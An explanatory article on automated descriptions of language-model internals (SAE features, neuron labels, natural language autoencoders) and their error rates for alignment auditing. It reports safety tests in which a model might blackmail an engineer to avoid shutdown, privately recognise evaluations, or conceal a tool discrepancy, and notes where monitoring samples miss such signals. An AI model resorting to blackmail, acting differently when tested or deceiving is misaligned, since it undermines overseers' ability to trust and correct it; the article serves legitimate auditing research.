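# Turning Millions of Automated Activation Descriptions into Findings an Auditor Can Act On

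## What are automated activation descriptions, and why are there so many?

An automated activation description is a short text in which one language model describes what some part of another language model responds to or represents. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models between input and output, have produced these descriptions in bulk since 2023. A language model's internals are numbers that nobody can read directly, and people can label only a tiny share of them by hand. Software can attempt to label all of them, for as little as a small fraction of a cent each. It has produced more descriptions than anyone can read, and some of them are wrong.

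One practical use of these descriptions is auditing, which Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) defines as investigating a model to determine whether it is misaligned, meaning roughly that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, staff place its model Claude in a simulation where it learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and finds compromising information about that engineer. They then check whether Claude resorts to blackmail. Good behaviour is weaker evidence if the model has recognised the scene as a test, and a model can represent that fact internally without mentioning it in its answer. An auditor can look for signs of this recognition in descriptions of the model's internal state.

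### Activations, neurons and features

A language model breaks text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it holds a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains that the first layer's list encodes little more than which token is present. The last layer's list determines the model's prediction of the next token. The layers in between add information the model has computed.

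In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the activation seemed to carry information about a rabbit. The model then ended the second line with "rabbit".

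A neuron is one of the model's internal units, and it outputs a single number for each token. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) gives references to the 1980s as an example of what a neuron might appear to detect. Most neurons are less specific, and a single one often fires on several unrelated kinds of text, because a model stores more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many of them.

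Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to try to separate the concepts that neurons mix together. An SAE is a second network trained to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry is called a feature and ideally stands for one concept. The interpretability company Goodfire published an SAE for layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. About 121 of this SAE's features are active at a time. On Neuronpedia, a website that hosts such dictionaries, feature 65475 has the description "movie titles" and feature 33610 has the description "will not lie".

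Another model added those names after the SAE was trained. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that training rewards an SAE only for reconstructing activations accurately from few entries. Whether the entries mean anything to a person doesn't affect the training. A new SAE is therefore a list of many thousands of directions that still have to be named.

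### Catalogues: one description per neuron or feature

Descriptions accumulate in two ways. A catalogue holds one description for each neuron or feature. Researchers write the catalogue once for a model and can reuse it in every audit of that model. A stream holds one description for each token the model processes, so it grows with every transcript an auditor examines.

Goodfire's SAE has a modest catalogue, with descriptions for about 61,500 of its 65,536 features. Goodfire removed about 3.5% of the features before release while filtering out harmful ones, which may explain some of the difference. This is a problem for auditors because features tied to harmful content may be the ones that interest them most. Goodfire invites safety researchers to request access to the removed features.

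The method for writing catalogues goes back to May 2023, when Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, described every neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model than the GPT-4 that did the describing. There were 307,200 of them. The procedure, as The Decoder reported at the time, has three steps:

- GPT-4 receives passages of text together with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short description of the pattern.
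- GPT-4 then receives the description without the real numbers, and predicts how strongly the neuron would fire on each token of a text.
- The software compares the predicted numbers with the real ones, and the closeness of the match becomes the description's score.

Only about 1,000 of the descriptions scored 0.8 or higher out of a maximum of 1. Still, the experiment showed that a machine could try to describe every neuron in a model. Most later work follows the same steps of collecting texts, describing them and scoring the descriptions.

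Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, extended the method from hundreds of thousands of neurons to millions of SAE features. Their open-source pipeline runs ten million tokens of general text through a model and records where each feature fires. For each feature, it selects 40 passages of 32 tokens in which the feature was active, marks the tokens on which it fired, and shows the passages to Llama 3.1 70B, which writes the description. To score the description, the pipeline gives it to a model along with a new set of passages, and the model has to pick out those on which the feature fires.

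In one of their examples, the passages include the phrases "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat", along with several uses of "return". The resulting description covers prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often a return or reversal. The descriptions vary a good deal in quality. Paulo and colleagues displayed descriptions of some of the features active in a random sentence. One read "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence", which a reader could check in seconds. Another, from the first layer, covered proper and common nouns for people, places, ideas or concepts, which excludes very little.

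Some of this variation comes from the choice of passages. If the describing model is given only the texts that activate a feature most strongly, its description tends to be concise and specific but miss the weaker activations. If it is given texts from the whole range, the description covers more cases but can be too broad to mean much. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes a prompt with ten documents that activate a feature and ten that do not, so that the description can be based on what separates them. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) fine-tunes a language model to describe a feature without example texts, using only the feature's direction, which is inserted among the model's internal numbers.

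Catalogues are also incomplete. In a Gemma 2 9B dictionary of 131,000 features, Paulo and colleagues found that on average 15% of the features in a layer never fired during the ten million tokens, and 30% fired no more than 200 times. With longer passages, matching the length used to train the SAE, only 5% never fired. A pipeline that learns from examples has little basis for describing a feature with few examples, and an auditor looking for a rare and hidden behaviour may well be looking for such a feature.

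There are so many dictionaries partly because each one usually covers a single layer. Gemma 2 9B, a small model by current standards, has 42 layers, so 131,000 features per layer would produce about 5.5 million entries. Cost hardly limits how many descriptions get written, since Paulo and colleagues put the price at $200 per million features. Checking the descriptions costs more. One of their cheaper scoring methods, with Llama 70B as the judge, costs $588 per 100,000 features, or roughly thirty times as much per description.

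### Streams: one description per token

A catalogue entry describes a feature across all the texts in which it fires. An auditor reading a particular transcript often wants to know what the model represented at the word where it went wrong. The natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in May 2026, describes any single activation in text, without a feature dictionary.

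An NLA consists of two models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt asking for a description of a vector. The scaled activation replaces the usual representation of one token in that prompt. The verbalizer then writes a description made up of four or five short snippets of text. The second model, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It receives only the description and outputs an estimate of the activation.

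This round trip makes training possible. Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so the verbalizer's descriptions can't be checked directly, but the reconstructed activation can be compared with the original. If *h* is the original activation, *z* the description and AR(*z*) the reconstruction, the two models are trained together to minimize the average of ‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖², the squared distance between the two lists of numbers.

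Starting this process from plain copies fails because the verbalizer has never received an activation as input in place of a word, so it writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut off texts at random points, record the activation at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarize the text up to that point by listing the four or five features a language model would rely on to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This step also gives the later descriptions their style and introduces whatever biases Opus 4.5 has about how language models work internally, which the researchers acknowledge they did not study carefully.

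The next stage is reinforcement learning, or training by reward. The verbalizer writes several candidate descriptions of each activation, and a candidate's reward is higher the closer the reconstructor's output is to the original activation. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting far from its warm-start style. Without such restraints, the two could develop a code that people can't read, because the objective doesn't require readable English. In some early runs that skipped the warm start, the text became garbled while reconstruction kept improving.

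The researchers report progress as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) ÷ (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

A value of 0 means the descriptions help no more than guessing the mean every time, and a value of 1 means perfect recovery. If guessing the mean gives an error of 1.0 and the NLA gives an error of 0.3, the fraction is 0.7. The warm start typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished Claude NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8.

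Šekrst and Geld argue that a successful reconstruction shows only that the description contained enough information to identify the activation, not that its statements are true. This matters because NLAs regularly confabulate, for instance by quoting phrases that appear nowhere in the text.

NLAs also take a lot of compute to train and run. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the reinforcement learning stage alone took a day and a half on sixteen H100 processors, and raised the fraction from 0.38 to 0.71. Once trained, the verbalizer generates about 500 tokens to describe the activation at a single token of a transcript. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than around ten thousand tokens, and many transcripts in real audits are longer than that. Each NLA covers only one layer, so an auditor who wanted to see a second layer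 would have to train a second NLA and would then have twice as much to read.

Two other tools produce different kinds of streams. One is the activation oracle, a model that answers questions about activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on about a million examples, including questions about a model's hidden instructions, yes-or-no classification questions, and predicting the words before or after a given activation. Training an 8-billion-parameter model took 10 hours of H100 processor time. In their opening illustration, a model trained for the game Taboo has to lead the user towards the word "tree" without saying it. The researchers insert that model's activations into the oracle's prompt and ask about the model's goal and the secret word.

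An oracle is convenient when the auditor already knows what to ask, but according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the question supplies a hint. If an auditor asks whether the model took the user to be Russian, the oracle can guess a plausible answer, whereas an NLA that mentions Russian unprompted had no such hint. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that an oracle can also do well on tests by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activation and answering from that text alone. Oracles increase the number of descriptions too, since each activation can have as many answers as the auditor has questions.

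*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which describes an activation with a ranked list of words instead of sentences. The lens estimates which words the activation would make the model more likely to say, now or later, on average over many contexts. Researchers can compute a list for every token at every layer, so a model with 80 layers would have 80 lists for each token.

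### How much there is to read

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 transcripts of 10,000 tokens each, a modest sample for a widely used model, and runs an NLA on every token. That gives 10 million descriptions. At ten seconds each, reading them would take about 28,000 hours, or almost 14 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year.

Ten seconds is also optimistic. A 500-token description runs to several hundred words, so a reader can skim it in ten seconds but can't check it against the transcript. The table uses the same ten seconds for the other collections.

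| Collection | Descriptions | Reading time at 10 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B | about 61,500 | about 170 hours |
| All neurons in GPT-2 XL | 307,200 | about 850 hours |
| One million SAE features | 1,000,000 | about 2,800 hours |
| NLA on one transcript of 10,000 tokens | 10,000 | about 28 hours |
| NLA on 1,000 such transcripts | 10,000,000 | about 28,000 hours |

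One person could read the smallest catalogue in a little over a month of full-time work, but they would still have much to do when they applied it to a transcript. About 121 features are active on each token, so a 10,000-token transcript has about 1.2 million feature activations, each with a catalogue entry to look up. The entries repeat, but the auditor still has to decide which activations matter.

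Generating the NLA stream for the 1,000 transcripts also takes a lot of compute, about 5 billion tokens of output. Researchers already respond by describing fewer tokens. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often Claude Opus 4.6 internally treated a test as a test, they took 50 random tokens from each transcript's responses and had another model grade the descriptions. Doing this for 1,000 transcripts would produce 50,000 descriptions, which would take about 140 hours to read at the same speed, and an auditor would see nothing from the other tokens.

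### What counts as a finding

Even an auditor who managed to read every description would not yet have any findings. A finding is a claim about a model that is specific enough for someone else to check and act on. It includes the evidence, the scope (which version of the model and what kinds of input the claim covers) and the frequency (how often the behaviour occurs, out of how many cases).

A description has none of this. The catalogue entry "will not lie" is a guess about what one feature responds to. It does not show whether the model lies, which conversations activate the feature, or what would change if someone switched the feature off. Even an accurate description can leave the feature's role unclear. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops, which might signal that the next word needs a capital letter or might count sentences. A description based on the input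 text would be the same in both cases.

Šekrst and Geld use an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues on Claude Haiku 3.5 to show what it takes to go further. The model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A map of its internal features showed that one associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". Šekrst and Geld say that the researchers had a hypothesis at this stage. The researchers then suppressed the Texas feature and put one for California in its place, and the model answered "Sacramento". For Šekrst and Geld, this test turned the hypothesis into a finding because the answer might not have changed. Deliberately changing activations to see whether behaviour changes as predicted is called steering.

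Evidence can also come from outside the model. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript where the reply came in Russian, NLA descriptions kept referring to Russian well before the model switched, and before any plausible cue in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language, and found early references to the eventual language in all of them. This led them to suspect that some training data contained prompts that had been translated into English and responses that had not. They searched for such data and found it.

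From the descriptions alone, an auditor could have said little more than that the model seemed preoccupied with Russian. The claim about the training data gives other staff a cause they can verify and correct. The finding is still incomplete, because the model had already switched languages in all five transcripts, so they don't show how often it did so.

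## How often is a description wrong?

No single error rate exists, partly because a description can be wrong in two ways. A feature may fire on text that its description does not cover, and an auditor who relies on the description will believe something false about the text. A feature may also not fire on text that fits its description, and an auditor who sees no activity will wrongly conclude that the concept is absent. Quality scores often combine these two errors, and each score has its own gaps.

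### How a description gets its score

All four methods in the table use a judge, a language model that never sees the real activations.

| Method | What the judge receives | What it predicts | What the score means | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The description and a text | How strongly the feature fires on each token | Correlation between predicted and real activations, with 1 as a perfect match | Weaker activations, because researchers usually test few texts and favour the strongest |
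| Detection | The description and a set of whole passages | Which passages activate the feature | Share of correct answers | Whether the description picks out the right word |
| Fuzzing | The description and passages with some words marked | Which passages have the right words marked | Share of correct answers | Whether the description picks out the right kind of passage |
| Intervention | The description, and texts the model wrote with and without a change to the feature | How likely the description is, given each text | How much likelier the description becomes after the change | Which inputs activate the feature |

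Bills and colleagues used the simulation method on GPT-2 XL. Paulo and colleagues estimate that, with Llama 70B as the judge, the cheaper version of simulation costs $3,600 per 100,000 features, about six times as much as detection.

Detection is the easiest to illustrate with numbers. Suppose the judge reads 200 passages, 100 of which activate the feature whose description covers words of directional movement, often a return. The judge picks out 90 passages as activating the feature, and 80 of them do.

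- Precision is the share of the judge's picks that are correct: 80 ÷ 90, or about 0.89.
- Recall is the share of activating passages that the judge picks: 80 ÷ 100, or 0.80.

The recall figure means that, according to the judge, the description does not fit one in five of the passages that activate the feature. The precision figure means that about one in nine of the passages that seem to fit the description do not activate the feature.

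Precision also depends on the share of passages that activate the feature. That share is half in this example, but Paulo and colleagues put it below 0.01% for a typical SAE feature. In a million ordinary passages, perhaps 100 would activate the feature. The same judge, using the same description, would find 80 of them but would also wrongly pick a tenth of the other 999,900. Fewer than one in a thousand of its picks would be correct.

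Paulo and colleagues compared the automatic scores with human ratings of 81 descriptions. Fuzzing agreed best, with a rank correlation of 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. Two methods that need less compute stayed below 0.35. Even the best automatic score therefore ranks descriptions only roughly as people would. EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, found that models and people wrote similar descriptions, so those written by people aren't necessarily better.

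### What the scores can't detect

Scores can be too high when the test passages resemble the ones used to write the description. For example, descriptions based only on a feature's strongest activations tend to miss its weaker ones, and a test that uses only the strongest activations would not reveal this. *Beyond Top Activations* criticises evaluations by paid human raters because they typically cover only the inputs that activate a unit most.

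Testing descriptions on new passages from the same collection doesn't fully solve the problem. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" always follows "Hello" in the collection, the describing model will probably leave out the condition. The description will still get a perfect score, because no test passage contains "Tom" without "Hello" before it.

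In an informal check, Dugan and colleagues had language models turn some of their descriptions into search patterns, then compared the matches with the real activations. About half of these descriptions had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of at least 99.5 out of 100. The other half were too broad to varying degrees.

Higher scores still tend to go with more accurate descriptions. Dugan and colleagues used SAE features to build detectors of AI-written text, then had Gemini rewrite documents to remove one described property at a time. If a description was accurate, the detector's output should have changed in line with that feature's contribution. The correlation between the change in output and the contribution ranged from 0.36 to 0.81. Keeping only features that scored above 0.7 raised the correlation in all six comparisons.

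Simulation, detection and fuzzing test only what activates a feature, but some features are easier to understand by their effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation but isn't activated by any simple pattern of inputs. Its detection score was 0.6, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. Across the features they tested, those with low fuzzing scores tended to score slightly higher on intervention. An auditor who discards every feature with a poor input-based score would lose some that affect what the model writes.

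*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the name "John" to the output in two unrelated settings, prompts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and prompts about who wrote one of the Gospels. The neuron's automated description covers what activates it but doesn't mention John, so a search for that name would miss it. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found that even the most confident GPT-4 descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons had high error rates, and that the neurons had little or no causal effect on how the model handled the concepts named.

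### Several meanings under one description

In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) studied what a single description leaves out. Their method, PRISM, collects 1,000 passages that strongly activate a neuron or feature and sorts them into five groups by meaning. A language model then describes each group. Earlier work had labelled one GPT-2 XL neuron as possibly having a single meaning. Using PRISM, Kopf and colleagues found that it responds to indefinite articles as well as to numbers and time periods.

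To score a description, another model writes ten texts that fit it. The score is the chance that one of these texts, picked at random, activates the neuron or feature more strongly than a random text does, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the descriptions cover | Earlier single description | PRISM, average of five | PRISM, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
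| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope SAE features | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

The best-of-five column overstates PRISM's performance, because Kopf and colleagues chose the best description after seeing the scores. An auditor reading five descriptions of one neuron wouldn't know which to trust. For GPT-2 XL, PRISM's descriptions did about as well on average as the single description, and in the other three cases they did worse. The GPT-2 XL result still suggests that a neuron can have a meaning that one overall description captures poorly. As a check, the researchers randomized the passages in each group and, separately, the descriptions, and both times the scores fell to near chance.

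PRISM always makes five groups, so its output doesn't show how many meanings a neuron has. *NeuronScope* (2026) breaks descriptions into conditions that can be tested separately, then groups similar ones. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, it averaged about five groups per neuron before a refinement step.

### Goodfire's neuron descriptions

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reported more encouraging results in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which Goodfire published that November. They found that most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, have either one role or one role that matters far more than the rest. The researchers grouped each neuron's activations by their part in the model's computation, whereas PRISM groups texts by meaning. This may explain some of the disagreement, since texts on different subjects can activate a neuron for the same reason.

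AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote the descriptions, which Tigges and colleagues tested in three ways:

- A judge used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- The researchers switched the neuron off and substituted activations predicted from the description. For strong activations, this recovered 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
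- A model used the description to write new texts, which activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

A vague description can pass the first test more easily than the last two, because random text rarely comes close to a neuron's subject. For example, one of Goodfire's neurons responds to Colorado. Few random passages mention Colorado or any other American state, so a judge given the description "American states" could do almost as well as one given "Colorado". Passages about Utah or the Colorado potato beetle would show whether the description was too broad.

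The same neuron also has a rare second role involving tornadoes. A description that left this out would lose little accuracy in a test where tornadoes seldom appear, but an auditor may be looking for such rare roles.

Goodfire's descriptions work best for strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues argue that these account for most of the neurons' effect on the model's predictions. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that these figures come from one model. To keep the rise in error to the same 2.9%, the largest Gemma 3 model had to keep 21.5% of its neurons active on each token, compared with 7.8% in Goodfire's test. In such a model, more of the weaker activations would need accurate descriptions.

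The measured error rate also depends on the choice of test texts. testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that one reason to study a model's internals is to anticipate problems no one has seen yet. A description that works on ordinary text may fail in the unusual situations that could cause such problems.

### Features that stay silent

If a "harmful requests" feature is inactive, an auditor might infer that the conversation contains no harmful request. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested whether this kind of inference is safe. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activate a feature and had it write ten similar ones. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it.

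Tian and colleagues didn't give the model that wrote the new texts any description of the feature, so a bad description couldn't cause a low result. In early trials, adding automated descriptions to the prompt had made the texts less likely to activate the feature. Based on the samples they read, the researchers attributed this to overly general descriptions.

The main test used a dictionary of one million features for Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) fired on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 (nearly 2% of the 1,347) that fired on no more than a fifth.

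Poor imitations don't seem to explain these failures. In a blind comparison, human raters judged 79% of the passages that failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate it.

The 6% figure is probably too low for the dictionary as a whole. The researchers left out rare features and those that often stopped firing when their example passages were shortened. These filters removed 79% of the sampled features. Larger dictionaries also had lower average sensitivity. One known cause is absorption, in which a specific feature fires in place of a general one. For example, a "math" feature may not fire on algebra because an "algebra" feature fires instead. An auditor who checks only the general feature would then miss the specific cases.

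### Features that don't come back

A description can also be accurate for a feature that exists in only one version of the dictionary. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026), Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues trained SAEs on activations from 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million.

Every SAE feature has one direction that determines when it fires and another that determines what it adds to the reconstruction. The researchers used each direction separately to search for the feature's best counterpart in the reference SAE. The looser test required both searches to find the same counterpart. The stricter test also required both pairs of directions to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The table gives the results for one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B.

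| Training tokens | Same counterpart found | Strict match |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

A second type of SAE did better on the strict test, with its pass rate rising from 28.4% to 47.3%. For both types, most features still failed the test at 50 million tokens, even though many of the smaller SAEs reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that another training run would find the same features.

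Matched features can also have very different descriptions. In one pair with moderate similarity, the smaller SAE's feature was described as being about medical topics such as cancer, and its counterpart as being about mathematical expressions, code and lists. In a pair with very high similarity, the two features had nearly the same description, covering comparative words such as those followed by "than". Ghosh and colleagues selected these pairs as illustrations, so they don't show how often descriptions disagree.

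Earlier research found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learn substantially different features. Later work, which Ghosh and colleagues cite, suggests that the unstable features carry little information individually and that groups of them capture similar information in each run. An auditor can therefore trust a broad pattern that recurs across SAEs more than a single feature from one SAE.

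### What NLAs get wrong about the text

An NLA description contains several claims, so some can be true while others are false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied claims about the input text, which they could check by reading the text. They ran the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary documents. Claude Haiku 4.5 then extracted the checkable claims from each description and judged whether they were true, although it made some mistakes.

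Claims about a passage's theme were true more often than claims about names, quotations or other details. In one case, the NLA correctly identified the subject as Korean historical records but named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text didn't mention. Most false claims were, like this one, related to the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the overall rate of false claims substantial. It stayed roughly flat during training, even as the descriptions became more informative in other tests.

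The researchers described each of the last ten tokens of a text and counted how often a claim made at the final token also appeared at the earlier ones. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true, so the researchers look mainly for recurring themes in NLA descriptions and give less weight to a detail that appears once.

They also tried checking claims by deleting them one at a time and measuring how much this worsened the output of the reconstructor, the model that turns a description back into an activation. On average, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false but relevant claim worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. A false claim can still help, since naming the wrong king of the right dynasty gives the reconstructor information about the dynasty. The results varied so much between texts that the method is only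 a weak check on any single claim.

None of this measures how often an NLA is wrong about the model's thinking. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody knows what thoughts an activation contains, so a description like "the model suspects a test" is harder to check than "the text mentions a king".

### False positives about the model's thinking

For an auditor, a false positive is a description that attributes to the model a suspicion or intention it didn't have. The closest thing to a test for this comes from the study of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues flagged a transcript if any of its 50 sampled descriptions indicated this awareness. They did this for 16 evaluations and, for comparison, for real use, where the model should have less reason to suspect a test.

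In internal coding sessions, one of the real-use groups, 2 of 50 transcripts (4%) were flagged, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. By contrast, the rate exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its own words. The measure also moved as expected in other experiments. It rose when the researchers steered the model towards evaluation awareness, fell when they steered it away, and fell or stayed the same when they made test prompts more realistic.

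This is good evidence that the descriptions respond to something connected with evaluation awareness, but it has several weaknesses as a measure of false positives. With only 50 transcripts, the true rate in that group could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. The researchers also couldn't confirm what the model believed in any transcript, so they had to assume it rarely suspected a test during real use. They warn against reading the results as absolute rates. For example, a score of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

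They also cannot rule out that the NLA's descriptions include its own inferences. The verbalizer starts as a copy of the model under study, so it might recognise a typical test scenario from the activation even if the original model had not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this possibility in general terms, though they think giving the verbalizer only a single activation, not the full text, makes it less likely.

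The comparison with real use also covers only one kind of thought, so an auditor has no comparable false-positive rate for descriptions that say a model intends to deceive someone. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 used a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand, and another interpretability method supported this. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. An auditor who read only the description at that token could easily have concluded that the model had planned to deceive.

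The method can also miss things, as on the blackmail evaluation, where the NLA measure flagged fewer transcripts than the model's own words did. The researchers think this is because the 50 sampled tokens often missed the short part of the response where the model mentioned its suspicion. The descriptions of neighbouring tokens didn't show that suspicion either.

### Why pooling doesn't remove shared errors

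Collecting more descriptions reduces random error in an estimated rate, but it doesn't correct errors that consistently go in one direction. The two flagged coding transcripts contained at least 2 flagged descriptions out of 2,500, or 0.08%. If the tool wrongly reported evaluation awareness at that rate and the model never suspected a test, ten million descriptions would still contain about 8,000 false reports.

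Errors that tend to occur together also make a large collection less informative than it looks. If *n* descriptions have errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, the number of independent descriptions they are worth is:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

With a correlation of 0.1, 50 descriptions are worth about 8.5 independent ones. Even a million would be worth no more than ten.

Nobody has measured the correlation between errors in NLA descriptions, but there are good reasons to expect one. The same verbalizer writes every description, and its early training used summaries from a single model, Claude Opus 4.5. Neighbouring tokens also share nearly all of their preceding text. A claim that appears at ten neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true than one that appears once, but the ten appearances are not independent confirmations.

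Catalogues have the same problem when one model writes all the descriptions from one collection of texts. If "Tom" always follows "Hello" in that collection, every feature that depends on the combination may get a description that leaves out "Hello". These descriptions would agree with one another and score well on passages from the same collection. An auditor who grouped them by wording would get a large, consistent cluster in which every description has the same mistake.

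## How can descriptions be grouped?

Grouping reduces how much an auditor has to read. If software sorts a million descriptions into 1,000 clusters and names each one, an auditor can read all the names in about three hours and open only the clusters that look relevant. A model usually writes those names, which adds new errors to those already in the descriptions. The clusters also depend on how similarity is defined. Two descriptions can have almost the same wording even though the features they describe push the model towards opposite answers.

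### Grouping by wording

The simplest method uses only the text. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude without staff having to read the conversations. The same steps work on any large collection of short texts:

1. A model extracts one attribute from each conversation, such as the task the user wanted done, and writes it as a short text.
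2. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the vectors into *k* clusters. It starts with *k* centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the assignments settle.
4. A model reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and a summary.
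5. The system groups these clusters into broader ones and names those too, which produces a hierarchy with a few dozen categories at the top and thousands at the bottom.

On 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the right broad category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations are probably harder to sort, as Tamkin and colleagues describe them as a continuum without clear gaps between types. The test scored broad categories, so it is weak evidence of how accurate the more detailed names below them are.

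The method is cheap. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, and at that rate ten million texts would cost about $4,900.

An NLA description contains several claims, perhaps about the subject, the genre and the likely next word. One problem with applying Clio's steps to these descriptions is that an embedding of the whole text may mostly reflect the subject. An auditor who wants to know whether the model suspected a test would then get clusters about cooking and tax law. Clio's extraction step could avoid this, because the question put to the extracting model determines which texts end up close together. The auditor could extract only the claims about how the model sees its situation and cluster those. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* does something similar when clustering documents, by keeping only the features whose labels resemble a chosen phrase.

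The other problem is that neighbouring tokens in a transcript tend to get similar descriptions, so a cluster of 5,000 descriptions might come from a single long conversation. To protect privacy, Clio ordinarily drops any cluster with too few separate accounts. An auditor should keep small clusters, but record how many transcripts each one draws on as well as how many descriptions it contains.

*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) applies the text method to SAE features. The tool covers the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 features per layer, and uses the descriptions on Neuronpedia. It clusters them with Ward's method, which starts with each description in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the spread within clusters. The user can view 90, 30 or 10 clusters, which average about 180, 550 or 1,600 features each. The tool labels each cluster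 with its five most distinctive words. This avoids the risk of a model inventing a theme, but labels such as "technical" or "medical" give the reader little information.

*Visual Persuasion* (2026) uses a similar method to study what influences the decisions of models that handle images. It clusters automatically written descriptions of changes and halves the number of clusters at each level, so 1,000 descriptions become 500 clusters, then 250, and so on. In the version behind its main results, each level above the first groups the summaries from the level below, so an error in an early summary can spread to every broader category built on it.

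Grouping descriptions by wording can miss related features, as an example from Li and colleagues shows. A user found a feature described as "references to superhero characters and their narratives" in a cluster labelled "individuals". The user then searched for other features that fired on names such as Superman and Batman, and found three in clusters labelled "technical", "medical" and "scientific". An auditor who opened only the "individuals" cluster would have missed all three. At least one of them fired on a jumble of unrelated text, so its place in the hierarchy meant little. The same search also led to a feature for characters from entertainment franchises, which fired on Harry Potter but not on Hercules.

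### Grouping by direction, firing or effect

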